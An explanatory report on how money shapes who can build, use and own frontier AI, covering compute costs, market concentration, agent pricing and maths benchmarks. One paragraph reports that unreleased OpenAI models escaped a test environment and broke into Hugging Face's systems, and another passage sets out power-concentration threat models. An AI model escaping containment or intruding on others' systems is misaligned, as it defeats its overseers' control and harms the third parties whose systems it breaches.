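# Wealth, access to powerful AI, and whether governments can prevent private concentration

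## What can be concentrated, and how money and the state each bear on it

A small number of private companies build the most capable general-purpose AI systems, called frontier models, and sell access to them to individuals, firms and governments. Building such a model takes a great deal of capital, and using one heavily costs far more than a household can spend. Purchasing power (what a person, firm or state can afford from income, wealth or borrowing) therefore partly determines who can do what with the technology. Researchers disagree about how strong that link is, how long a bought advantage lasts, and whether governments can weaken the link without leaving everyone with less. The last question became practical in the summer of 2026, when the US government for the first time decided who could use particular commercial models.

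Customers already pay very different amounts for AI. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, sells three plans for heavy individual users, one of which costs $200 a month for a set allowance of use, according to OpenAI's *What is ChatGPT Pro*. Futurism's *What's the Damage?* reported that some power users in the technology industry run up monthly bills above $150,000, more than 750 times as much. These customers pay by the token, a small piece of text such as a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. They use so many because they run agents, AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks with tools and little human direction. An agent can process thousands of tokens of background with every prompt. The Tribune's *Agentic AI costs emerge as new threat to corporate budgets* cites an estimate by Gorilla Logic, a technology company, that two agentic coding tools could cost $3,000 per engineer per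 month, which comes to $144 million a year for a firm with 4,000 engineers.

These figures are at the top of the range. Ramp, an expense-management company, found that only about 31% of companies spend more than $10,000 a month on AI, according to Digiday's *Inside the complex anatomy of agency AI bills*. By June 2026, even companies as rich as Meta, Uber and AT&T were capping their employees' AI use to limit costs, as Constantin reported in *Tokenminimizing* (2026). Spending 750 times as much also doesn't produce 750 times the result. Very similar agents tend to duplicate each other's work, and *Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which the returns from adding more of them fall sharply.

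### From chips to paid access

A frontier model comes near the end of a long chain of suppliers. Mines and refineries produce the minerals. ASML, a Dutch company, makes the only machines that can print the most advanced chips, and TSMC of Taiwan dominates advanced packaging, the step that joins processor and memory into a working AI chip. Nvidia designs most of those chips. Cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google install them in data centres and rent out the processing capacity, known as compute. Developers use compute first to train a model, a large one-time expense, and then to run it, which is called inference and costs money each time. Application builders, firms and consumers then buy access to the model.

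Money plays a part at every link in the AI supply chain. It buys chips, provided that governments allow the sale. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, planned to spend about $14 billion on Nvidia chips in 2026 if Nvidia could sell its H200 processor in China, according to a database built from public documents for *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026). Money also pays for data centre buildings and power, but physical limits can get in the way, since a new American power plant typically waits about five years for a grid connection. Investors fund training before the model earns anything, and customers pay for subscriptions and tokens. A sufficiently wealthy person can also buy shares in the companies along the chain without using a model.

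Concentration varies a great deal from link to link. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measured it with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, the standard measure in merger review. The index is the sum of the squares of each firm's percentage market share, so a monopoly scores 100² = 10,000 and ten equal firms score 1,000. Dividing 10,000 by the score gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce it. US agencies call a market highly concentrated above 1,800, the equivalent of between five and six equal firms. The table gives Akimitsu's figures, with the equivalent number of equal firms added in the last column.

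| Link in the chain | Leading share | Index | Equivalent equal firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of frontier models | 19% (top firm) | about 1,150 | 8.7 |
| Cloud infrastructure | 63% (top three) | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| High-bandwidth memory | about 57% (top firm) | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Advanced packaging | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| Most advanced chip-printing machines | 100% (ASML) | about 10,000 | 1.0 |

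Further up the supply chain, countries matter more than firms. China produces about 99% of the world's primary gallium, a metal that chipmakers need, and in 2024 it banned gallium exports to the United States. Akimitsu points out that a higher price for such an input is little threat, because it raises the cost of the finished product only in proportion to the input's share of that cost. If an input makes up 1% of the cost, a 10% price increase adds only about 0.1%. But if the supply stops, a manufacturer cannot make the product, however much money it has.

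The low score for model use probably understates how concentrated use is elsewhere, because it comes from OpenRouter, a platform designed to let customers switch between models. Cen and colleagues, who counted publicly reported relationships between companies instead of tokens, found models to be the second most concentrated part of the network, after compute and hardware. The model segment contained 1,204 companies but was as concentrated as a segment of about 28 equal companies. This measure has its own bias, because the search began from 36 large developers and reports of deals give little information about their size. Cen and colleagues also conclude that concentration is rising even as the number of companies grows. Increases in overall inequality and in the share held by the top tenth support this, but the effective number of equal companies also rose, which indicates lower concentration.

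### Building, using and owning

"Concentration" can mean that a few holders have a large share of the ability to build frontier models, the ability to use them at scale, or the ownership of the firms and chips. People often argue about all three at once, but one can become more concentrated without the others doing so.

The ability to build frontier AI models looks dispersed when measured by developer but concentrated when measured by country. Akimitsu estimates a concentration index of about 490 by developer in 2025, equivalent to about 20 organisations of equal size. By country, the index for the same set of models rose from about 2,977 in 2023 to about 5,539 in the first seven months of 2026, because the United States and China now account for nearly all of them. The developer figure overstates competition at the very top because the 2025 sample defines "frontier" broadly enough to include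 164 models. The 2026 country figure is provisional because it covers only part of the year and 23 models.

Sharp and colleagues distinguish three aspects of access to using AI agents: whether someone can get an agent at all, how good it is, and how many they can run. A cheap subscription may give more people an agent without narrowing the gaps in quality and number. Open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that anyone with enough hardware can run them, remove one barrier to both using AI and building on it. Compute and engineering skill then become the scarce inputs, which again favours those with more resources.

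Ownership of AI can become more concentrated even as more people use it. By December 2024 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, was available to a mass audience inside the social network X. In March 2025 xAI bought X, and in February 2026 SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought xAI. These deals combined three companies into one, while X's users kept their access to a chatbot. Ownership can also spread without giving people more access to powerful AI. Huang and Manning, in *Here's How To Share AI's Future Wealth*, propose a national fund, modelled on Norway's oil fund, that would give citizens a stake in AI companies. A citizen could receive a dividend from such a fund and still be unable to afford more than a basic agent.

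### Private hands, and why people worry about them

"Private hands" covers developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, chip and cloud companies, investors, large corporate customers, and a few very rich individuals. These categories overlap. Microsoft, for example, has invested more than $13 billion in OpenAI, sells it cloud services, and distributes its models. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) distinguishes vertical integration, where one firm spans the links of a chain, from horizontal integration, where a firm controls a single link. Both can produce market power, because a firm that controls a bottleneck can raise prices or refuse to supply a rival further down the chain. In the map by Cen and colleagues, government appears mostly as a buyer, with US federal agencies and the military among the actors furthest downstream.

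The worry about political power rests more on forecasts. Large undertakings have so far needed the cooperation of many people; the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 at its peak. *Extreme power concentration*, a profile by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, argues that an AI workforce would remove the need to persuade them. Anthropic has sketched a future in which companies of 100 people do the work of 100,000, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Huang and Manning add that governments listen to citizens partly because they depend on their taxes, and that they would depend on them less if AI systems generated most of the wealth. In the extreme version, a small group ends up controlling the state. 80,000 Hours concedes that commercial competition might instead keep giving everyone better models, and that no company today earns as much as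 1% of world output.

The evidence for unequal bargaining is firmer, though small in scale. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 of the company's employees let AI agents buy and sell their belongings for them, each with a $100 budget. In two of the market's four runs, Anthropic randomly assigned each person either Claude Opus 4.5, then its best model, or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Opus users completed about two more deals each than Haiku users. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less, roughly 12 to 13% of the mean price of $20.05. Instructions to bargain aggressively made no significant difference. Participants rated the two models' deals as equally fair (4.05 and 4.06 on a seven-point scale), and of the 28 people who had each model once, 11 preferred the results of their Haiku run.

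The participants were volunteers from one office haggling over bicycles and ping-pong balls, and Anthropic sells both models, so the percentages can't be assumed to hold for house purchases or wage negotiations. Random assignment does make it hard to attribute the results to anything except the model. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) leaves open whether inequality between agents is worse than existing inequality, since a rich person can already hire a better lawyer, and notes that agents could also free people from the power online platforms now have over them.

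Concentrating AI capability and spreading it both create security risks, and *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023) listed safety risks under each. In July 2026 unreleased OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, so a capable system can do damage while only one private firm has it. Wider access gives more people the chance to misuse such a system, and anyone who wants to spread capability for the sake of fairness has to account for this risk.

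There is also a serious case for leaving private wealth alone. Investors took the risk of financing these models, and competition between developers has since pushed prices down. In IT Brew's *A survival guide for your AI bills*, Ramp's lead economist, Ara Kharazian, says that businesses still buy the top models, but "the Ferrari is just getting really, really, really cheap". OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Go* presents advertising as a way to keep free and low-priced plans available. This is a good argument that private funding raises the overall level of access, but a weaker one that it narrows the gap between users, because the same announcement reserved full access to OpenAI's most powerful model for Pro subscribers. Huang and Manning point out that American public agencies, including the National Science Foundation, paid for much of the foundational research.

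### What the state can do, and how to judge it

Governments can require a firm to get a licence before it builds, releases, sells or exports something. Export controls limit sales of goods, software or technology to foreign countries or foreign persons, and the US Commerce Department can impose a licence requirement on a single company through a private "is-informed letter". A state can also restrict who uses a model, for instance to trusted partners, which are organisations that a developer or a government has approved. This is non-price rationing, which allocates a scarce good by need, rank, lottery or approval rather than by willingness to pay. Competition authorities can block mergers, open bottlenecks to rivals or break up firms. Governments can also provide compute or models to people who could not otherwise buy them, use industrial policy to pay for new factories and refineries at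 home, and redirect part of the profits through taxes and public shareholdings.

Some of these measures work against each other. In the economic model of *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* (2025), concentrated markets make broad benefits easier to fund because they create larger profits to tax. An authority that made the market more competitive would therefore reduce the tax revenue available to share.

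The test of any control is whether it weakens the link between wealth and capability, merely reduces total access, or lets officials decide who gets access. Suppose a wealthy firm can run 10,000 agents and a small one 100. A rule that halves both numbers takes 5,050 agents out of use and leaves the ratio at 100 to 1. A public grant that lets the small firm run 900 more cuts the ratio to 10 to 1 and raises the total, at the taxpayer's expense. If an official approves the small firm and refuses the wealthy one, the official's decision determines access instead of money, at least until wealthy firms learn how to win approval. A single control can have several of these effects, and they can differ for building, using and owning.

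Anthropic's Economic Index report of September 2025 gives one rough baseline for use. It compared each country's share of Claude use with its share of working-age population and found a strong correlation with income. Use was 4.6 times the expected level in Singapore, 2.9 times in Canada, 0.27 times in India and 0.2 times in Nigeria. India ranks second by total use in Anthropic's *Economic Research*, so the picture depends on whether one measures total use or use per head. The figures cover one company's product and compare countries, not people, and richer countries also tend to have better internet connections and more office work. A control that weakened the link between wealth and use should flatten the gradient, but so would a rule that cut use in Singapore and Canada without adding users in Nigeria.

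## Buying the ability to build frontier models

Very few companies can afford to build a frontier model, though many people can buy some access to one. A developer needs chips, buildings to house them, power to run them, and researchers. It also needs money for failed experiments before the training run that produces the final model.

### What a frontier model costs

The best-known estimates cover training. In *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) added up hardware, energy, cloud rental and staff costs, and found that the cost of training the most compute-intensive models had grown 2.4 times a year since 2016 (90% confidence interval 2.0 to 2.9). At that rate, costs rise about 80-fold in five years. These costs are amortised, so they include chips only for the part of their working life used to train the model. Chips and staff were the largest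 expenses for models such as GPT-4 and Google's Gemini. The team projected in a summary of the work, *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* (2024), that the largest models would cost more than $1 billion to train by 2027.

Newer estimates of the pace differ. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the resources going into AI, estimates that training costs grow 3.5 times a year. The compute used to train frontier language models has grown faster, about 5 times a year since 2020, partly because chips have become more cost-effective. Poleg, in *The price of the frontier*, used Epoch AI's database and found that the cost of the most expensive training run to date rose only tenfold between GPT-4 in 2023 and July 2026. That is roughly a doubling every year, while growth of 3.5 times a year would have raised the cost more than 60 times. Missing data may explain part of the gap.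 Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that there is little information on how much compute closed models have used since early 2025. The most expensive run on Poleg's chart is still in the hundreds of millions of dollars.

Even an accurate estimate of the final training run's cost would understate the cost of building a frontier model. Most of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to research and experiments rather than final training runs, and other laboratories show the same pattern, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). A newcomer with enough money to copy one training run would still lack the experimental results OpenAI used to decide what to run. Media reports put OpenAI's spending on cloud compute in 2025 at $16 billion, and the company divided its compute about evenly between development and serving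 customers. If the spending divided the same way, development cost OpenAI about $8 billion that year, many times the price of the most expensive run on Poleg's chart. OpenAI's president has testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026.

Staff are expensive for a related reason. It takes years to learn how to build a frontier model, so higher pay doesn't quickly produce more people who can do it. Korinek and Vipra (2024) point out in *Concentrating Intelligence* that a new company often has to pay a premium to hire from the market leaders. Researchers also prefer employers with a lot of compute, because they can work on better models there. Meta had both money and chips when it tried to catch up in 2025, but its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, still recruited researchers personally and delivered soup to them by hand.

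Training data used to be cheap, but by 2024, 79% of American news sites were blocking OpenAI's data-collecting software. This gives an advantage to companies such as Google and Meta that hold large stores of their own data. Developers can make up for the shortage by generating training text with other models, but they then have to spend more on compute.

### Who owns the chips

A few very large cloud and internet companies, called hyperscalers, pay for most of the hardware. In 2025 Microsoft's capital spending was about $110 billion, Google's about $90 billion and Meta's $72 billion, according to Epoch AI. Oracle spent about $35 billion in the four quarters to November 2025. Amazon spent more than any of them, but a large minority of its total went to warehouses and other retail infrastructure. None of these companies reports how much of its capital spending is for AI.

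Hyperscalers' capital spending has been growing by about 70% a year and already consumes most of their operating profits. The companies' guidance for 2026 pointed to similar growth. Epoch AI expects worldwide capital spending on AI to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026, almost 1% of world economic output.

This spending has made ownership of compute more concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI compute in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Google alone owned about a quarter, mostly in TPUs, the chips it designs for itself. Meta owned about a tenth.

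These shares are estimates, because no public register of AI chips exists. Epoch AI works out how many chips each maker has sold, mainly from reported revenue and average prices, and then assigns them to owners. Nvidia has disclosed several times that its four or five largest customers account for about half of its data-centre revenue. Analysts estimate that Microsoft accounted for about 21% of that revenue in 2024, Meta for 11%, and Amazon and Google for about 8% each. Epoch AI checks its results against capital spending, which led it to raise Meta's share for 2025 to about 13%. To add different chips together, it converts them into equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip by comparing how many 8-bit operations each can perform per second. Google's TPUv7 counts as about 2.3 H100s. Actual performance depends on the task, so these shares only approximate how much useful work each company's chips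 can do.

Ownership by country is even more lopsided. In Epoch AI's data, Chinese companies together held just over 5% of AI compute at the end of 2025, less than any one of the leading American hyperscalers, and their share had fallen over time. *Scientific Discovery in the Age of AI and Supercomputing* (Bianchini, Geuna and Shermatov, 2025) cites a higher figure for China, around 15% of AI supercomputing power in April 2025, against roughly 75% for the United States. That measure groups supercomputers by country, while Epoch AI assigns chips to the company that owns them, wherever the chips are. Epoch AI also leaves out smuggled chips and the compute that Chinese companies rent abroad. Including smuggled chips would not change the ranking, because closing the gap would take millions, and researchers estimate that a little over 100,000 restricted Nvidia chips reached China in 2024.

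The companies that own the chips often don't build the models. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of their hardware, while Google and Meta use much of theirs for advertising, recommendations and, in Google's case, cloud customers. The table gives Epoch AI's estimates of how much compute the five best-supplied developers were using in December 2025, in millions of H100-equivalents.

| Developer | Median estimate | 90% interval | Main source of compute |
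|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | Rents from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | Parent company |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | Rents from Amazon and Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | Parent company, plus some rented |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | Mostly its own |

The medians add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, out of perhaps 16 million in operation worldwide at the time. So the five developers used well under half of the total, and the ability to build frontier models was less concentrated than ownership of the chips. The intervals are too wide to tell whether OpenAI or Google DeepMind had more.

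A developer that rents computing power depends on its cloud provider. Microsoft's investment originally made it OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider, and Korinek and Vipra warned that Microsoft could use this position against OpenAI once Microsoft had competing models. OpenAI has since also signed contracts with Google and Amazon. A developer with enough money can avoid relying on a single provider, but Google and Amazon also sell AI models.

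### The natural-monopoly argument

A natural monopoly is a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than two. In 2023 Korinek and Vipra argued in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* that the market for the most capable AI models tends towards natural monopoly. Training is a large one-time expense and each further use costs little, so a firm with more customers can spread the training cost over more sales and charge less.

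A little algebra shows how strong the effect can be. Let F be the fixed cost of building a model, c the cost of producing one more unit of output, and q the number of units sold. The average cost of a unit is F/q + c. Suppose two firms each spend $1 billion on equally good models, and a unit is a million tokens, which costs $1 to produce. Customers buy 1 billion units in total at $3 each.

| Seller | Units sold | Fixed cost per unit | Average cost | Profit at a $3 price |
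|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either of two equal firms | 500 million | $2.00 | $3.00 | $0 |
| Firm with 90% of sales | 900 million | $1.11 | $2.11 | $800 million |
| Firm with 10% of sales | 100 million | $10.00 | $11.00 | −$800 million |
| A single seller | 1,000 million | $1.00 | $2.00 | $1 billion |

Two equal firms just break even. If one takes 90% of sales, it can cut its price to $2.50 and still make $350 million, while its rival would have to charge $11 to cover its costs. A single seller would save the $1 billion that the second firm spends building the same thing. Korinek and Vipra accept that a single producer would be most efficient in this narrow sense, but it would also have considerable power over its customers.

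The number of firms a market can support follows from the same figures. At $3 a unit, customers pay $2 billion more than the cost of production, enough for two firms to each cover a fixed cost of $1 billion. If the cost of building a model doubles, the market can support only one firm, unless sales also double. The number of firms therefore depends on whether training costs or the market grows faster, and Korinek and Vipra say it is unclear which will.

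Low prices today are consistent with the argument. Once both firms have spent their $1 billion, each gains by undercutting the other as long as the price stays above $1, and at $1 neither recovers its investment. Many observers believed in 2024 that leading laboratories were charging barely enough to cover their running costs. Korinek and Vipra compare this with the early years of online platforms, when companies accepted heavy losses until a few survivors could raise prices. They call this risk "market tipping". AI models lack one of the forces that tipped those markets, since ChatGPT doesn't become much more useful to one person when others join. But users tend to stay with the service they know, and one model can serve many industries with minor changes, which further favours large sellers.

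The argument is weaker if running a model is expensive. If it costs $10 a unit instead of $1, the average costs of the large and small firms become $11.11 and $20, so the small firm's are 1.8 times the large firm's, compared with 5.2 times before. A 10% saving on running costs would be worth $1 a unit instead of 10 cents, so a small firm with more efficient chips or software has more to gain. The present industry is closer to this case than to the textbook one, because serving customers took about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025.

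### From revenue to more compute

Developers have to pay to build each new generation of models, whereas the simple model treats the cost of building as a single payment. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (Marciniak, 2026) describes a cycle in which compute produces better models, which attract customers, and the revenue pays for more compute. Scaling laws, which predict how much a model will improve with more training compute, make investors more willing to fund the next generation. Better models also help their developers write code and do research, creating a second cycle that may let the leading developer move further ahead.

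Anthropic's accounts fit Marciniak's description. Its annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and its spending on compute reportedly doubled from about $3 billion in that quarter to $6 billion in the next. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that it spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, and that compute spending is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic, which started with less, and threefold at OpenAI. The cycle benefits whichever companies are currently winning customers, and in 2026 these included companies other than the largest spender.

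Large firms can also use their money to reserve scarce computing capacity years in advance, Marciniak notes, leaving smaller firms that arrive later with what remains. In January 2025 The Information, a technology news site, reported that Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta had each ordered at least $10 billion of Nvidia's then-new Blackwell systems. In April 2026 Anthropic signed deals with Amazon and Google for several more gigawatts of capacity. It also agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, one of xAI's data centres in Memphis, and part of a second, for up to $15 billion a year. University researchers and start-ups rent AI chips in the same market, where the hourly price rose by about 30% in 2026. Epoch AI considers OpenAI and Anthropic the most likely cause of the increase.

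Money can't fix some shortages right away. One industry analyst claimed that Google had to buy many Nvidia chips because it couldn't get enough of its own TPUs. Very few suppliers make advanced memory and packaging, as Akimitsu's concentration figures showed, so a developer whose supplier is sold out has few alternatives. Suppliers can also choose customers for reasons other than price. Nvidia gave CoreWeave, then a new cloud company, preferential access to its chips, which helped CoreWeave compete with the hyperscalers.

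Electricity is a separate constraint. OpenAI's data centres had a capacity of 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, enough for about 1.5 million average American homes, up from 0.2 gigawatts two years earlier. Its internal forecast for 2027 puts capacity in the low double digits of gigawatts. Growth on this scale depends on public decisions about who may connect to the grid and who pays for new lines. Ireland's energy regulator has adopted a new connection policy for data centres, and Ohio has introduced special tariffs that put more of the financial risk on large users. In parts of London, competition for grid capacity has been linked to delays in building homes.

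If the two leading developers' computing power keeps growing faster than the world's supply, their share will rise. Epoch AI illustrates this with a calculation, which is not a forecast, that starts with OpenAI and Anthropic together holding 20%, slightly above its estimate for the end of 2025. If their compute quadruples each year while the world's triples, their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. New computing capacity has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, and Epoch AI doubts that capital spending can keep accelerating unless AI greatly speeds up economic growth. A developer's growth can also reverse, because a company that has committed to years of data-centre payments is in trouble if its customers leave.

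### Evidence against a monopoly

In September 2023, Korinek and Vipra described a market in which GPT-4 was clearly ahead, but they later had to revise that account. By November 2024, 16 laboratories had models that ranked above the original GPT-4 on the LMSYS leaderboard, which scores models by asking people to choose between two anonymous answers. OpenAI's best model led Google's by 37 points, which means users would prefer its answer about 55% of the time. They would prefer the fourth-placed model's answer to the leader's about 42% of the time. Anthropic held first place in March 2024 and Google in August, and OpenAI held it before and after them. OpenAI repeatedly released an update soon after losing the lead. It also cut the cost of producing a given amount of text by 92% in less than 20 months.

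The leaderboard records which answers people like, so it may miss differences on long or difficult tasks, but it does show that a large market share didn't secure a lasting lead in quality. At the end of 2023, OpenAI's models accounted for about 69% of spending on generative AI, including sales through Microsoft, yet other developers overtook it within months. Anthropic spent only a little over 40% as much as OpenAI on cloud compute in both 2024 and 2025, but Epoch AI now treats the two as joint leaders in the market for language models. Meta, by contrast, owned more compute at the end of 2025 than OpenAI rented and was still trying to catch up.

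Chinese developers are the hardest case to reconcile with the view that spending determines who can build frontier models. In November 2024 Korinek and Vipra listed 01 AI, Zhipu AI and Qwen, Alibaba's model group, as ranking very close to the four leaders. A year later, all Chinese companies together owned about 1 million H100-equivalents, fewer than OpenAI alone was using. A model from Z.ai, another name for Zhipu, now leads the open-weight models in Epoch AI's cyber rankings, at the level the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. Epoch AI does not break down the Chinese total by developer or count compute rented abroad, so the comparison cannot show what any one laboratory spent. It is also cheaper to be a few months behind than to be first.

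But most of the challengers were rich or had rich backers. Alphabet and Amazon invested in Anthropic, and Alibaba and Tencent in the Chinese developers Moonshot and Baichuan. Anthropic's founders were former OpenAI employees, so a new developer can start without a fortune, but it must raise money from wealthy investors. Incumbents compete for that money too. OpenAI required investors in its October 2024 funding round to agree not to invest in its rivals. Several start-ups that could not keep up with rising costs, including Inflection AI and Adept, lost their founders or staff to Microsoft and Amazon in deals that resembled takeovers.

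Competition has given customers lower prices and several good models to choose from, but competition to build at the frontier is better described as "rivalry among the very rich". Korinek and Vipra expected strong competition below the frontier, because older chips and less specialised engineers are enough there. xAI reached third place on the leaderboard 17 months after Elon Musk founded it, which Korinek and Vipra took as proof that the market was open to "someone willing to spend the requisite amounts". Less than two years later, xAI was renting some of its data centres to Anthropic and Google.

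## Buying more and better use of finished models

A customer who could never afford a training run can still buy a lot of work from a finished model. The simplest way to get better results is to choose a stronger model, but the customer can also have the same model reason for longer before it answers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the product page for the company's most capable model, lists five levels of reasoning effort, from low to max. Longer reasoning costs more because it uses more tokens.

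A customer can also pay for many attempts at the same task. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. An agent that succeeds 10% of the time has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, and a 99.5% chance in 50. The customer also needs a way to recognise the successful attempt, which is easy when software can check the answer but hard for a task such as writing a business plan. Finally, a customer can divide a large job among many agents that work at the same time.

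Sharp and colleagues call the resulting differences in power and outcomes "agentic inequality", and sort them by availability, quality and quantity. An agent may be unavailable to someone because no company sells it in their country or the law forbids it. Where an agent is offered, it may still cost too much or not work in their language. Even people with access to a model may lack a working agent, which needs additional software and often specialist skill to set up.

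Quality covers an agent's knowledge and reasoning, its speed, its reliability, the tools it can use, and its disposition, such as how aggressively it bargains. Sharp and colleagues expect reasoning and tools to matter most for inequality. Reasoning determines how difficult a task the agent can do, and tools determine whether it can act or only advise. Even if good reasoning becomes cheap, banks and software platforms may still decide whose agents can connect to their systems.

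Several limited agents sometimes outperform a single better one, particularly if they use different models, instructions or tools. A customer with a small budget can therefore sometimes use many cheap agents instead of one expensive agent, although a customer with a large budget can buy a varied group of good ones.

Unlike earlier office software, agents also compete directly with one another. Someone whose agent fills in a tax form correctly loses nothing when a neighbour buys a better agent. But if the two agents are bargaining over a car, the neighbour's upgrade may cost the first person money. Whether a cheap agent is good enough therefore depends on the task and, when agents compete, on what the other side can afford.

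### What $20, $2,000 and $2 million buy

For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI charges $10 per million input tokens (what the model reads) and $50 per million output tokens (what it writes). GPT-6 Sol costs $2 and $10, and GPT-6 Luna costs $0.10 and $0.50. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 cost the same as Astra (Willison, 2026, *GPT‑6 Astra*). The table shows the total number of input and output tokens that three monthly budgets buy at OpenAI's list prices, assuming five input tokens for every output token.

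| Monthly budget | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | 1.2 million | 6 million | 120 million |
| $2,000 | 120 million | 600 million | 12 billion |
| $2 million | 120 billion | 600 billion | 12 trillion |

If an agent reads 10,000 tokens and writes 2,000 at each step of a task, each step costs 20 cents on Astra. The $20 customer can afford 100 steps a month, or about three a day. The $2,000 customer can afford 10,000 steps a month, and the $2 million customer can afford 10 million.

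A customer with $20 can buy as many tokens from Luna as a customer with $2,000 can buy from Astra. People with little money can therefore buy a large number of tokens, as long as the cheapest model can do the job. If only Astra can do it, the customer with $2,000 can buy 100 times as many tokens as the customer with $20.

Sellers also offer discounts for certain kinds of use. Agents often send the same background material to the model at every step. A provider can store (cache) this material and charge less for rereading it. Sending 20,000 tokens of background to Astra 50 times costs $10 at the normal input price. With caching it costs $1.23, because the first copy costs $12.50 per million tokens and the other 49 cost $1 per million. Anthropic charges even less for rereading on Fable 5.1, at 2.5% of the standard input price. Anthropic's *Claude Model Pricing* also lists batch processing,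 for work that can wait, at half the usual rate.

Small customers can get these discounts too, but caching saves the most for people who repeatedly run agents over the same material. Anthropic also charges $0.08 per hour of running time for its managed agents, on top of the charge for tokens. Running one continuously for 30 days adds $57.60, and running a thousand adds $57,600.

Most individuals pay for a subscription rather than by the token, and their plan determines which models they can use and how much. When OpenAI launched Astra in September 2026, it promised access to subscribers on the Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise plans, but not to users on the free plan.

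### What extra spending has bought in mathematics

Mathematics is a good place to measure the effect of spending, because software can check a proof. In September 2026 Epoch AI published a test built on conjectures posed or popularised by Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who maintains a catalogue of Erdős's problems, chose 68 that were still open in August and whose solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal. A model had to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language for computer-checkable proofs. It had no internet access, one attempt per conjecture, and a limit of $300 and 72 hours of working time.

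Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that only one of the five models tested, a pre-release version of Astra, solved any of the 68 problems. It solved two, at a cost of $218 and $247. Epoch AI then tested the same model again with larger budgets and different agent set-ups. Across all attempts, Astra solved five problems.

| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
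|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

The original run cost roughly $20,000, or $10,000 per solution. All the attempts together cost over $220,000, or $44,000 per solution. So Epoch AI spent eleven times as much to get two and a half times as many solutions. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom conclude that spending more yields more solutions, but they warn that the extra attempts were unsystematic and call for a proper study of how the number of solutions increases with budget.

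A pricing error provided a small test of a higher limit. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so Epoch AI's software used those of an older, cheaper model, and the attempts that hit the limit actually cost $545 to $572 each. With the limit nearly doubled, Astra also disproved problem 1, for $405, which raised the number of solutions from two to three. Adamczewski and Bloom left that solution out of the score. But the model's budget tool showed the wrong figures, which may have affected how Astra paced its work.

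The benefit of trying again depended heavily on the problem. On problems 548 and 571, one attempt in three succeeded, so a customer who could pay for only one attempt would probably have got nothing. Epoch AI made 172 attempts on 56 other conjectures without a single success, so a few more attempts at a similar price bought nothing on most of the list. All 14 successes came from five problems, and they would have been spread over far more if every attempt had had the same chance.

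Much of the money went to failed attempts. The cheapest successful attempts at each of the five problems cost about $1,600 in total, which a customer with $2,000 could afford. A budget of $20 would not have covered any of them. But nobody knew beforehand which problems Astra could solve, and a large budget let Epoch AI pay to find out.

The choice of model mattered more than the budget in this test. The same $300 bought about twice as many tokens from GPT-5.6 Sol as from Astra, but Sol solved nothing. Neither did Claude Fable 5.1, which had the same price per token as Astra. The difference between two solutions and none in 68 attempts could be chance, but Astra succeeded in all ten of its attempts at problems 74 and 126, while the other four models failed in all eight of theirs.

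Such results can look very cheap when successes are published without the failures. In August OpenAI announced new results on ten open problems at a reported cost of around $2,000. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, thezvi pointed out that this figure leaves out failed attempts and the cost of developing Astra. By 29 October, 17 of the 68 Erdős conjectures had been solved, many of them in a single OpenAI release of over 700 proofs, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). AI companies disclose little about how they get their best mathematical results, so it is hard to say how much of the increase came from spending and how much from better models or methods.

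The test may also understate what each dollar buys, because the model has to write the whole proof in Lean as well as find it. OpenAI's 18-page solution to another Erdős problem took 1.2 million lines of code in Lean. But most paid work has no automatic checker, so a customer who buys 50 attempts also has to pay someone to choose among them.

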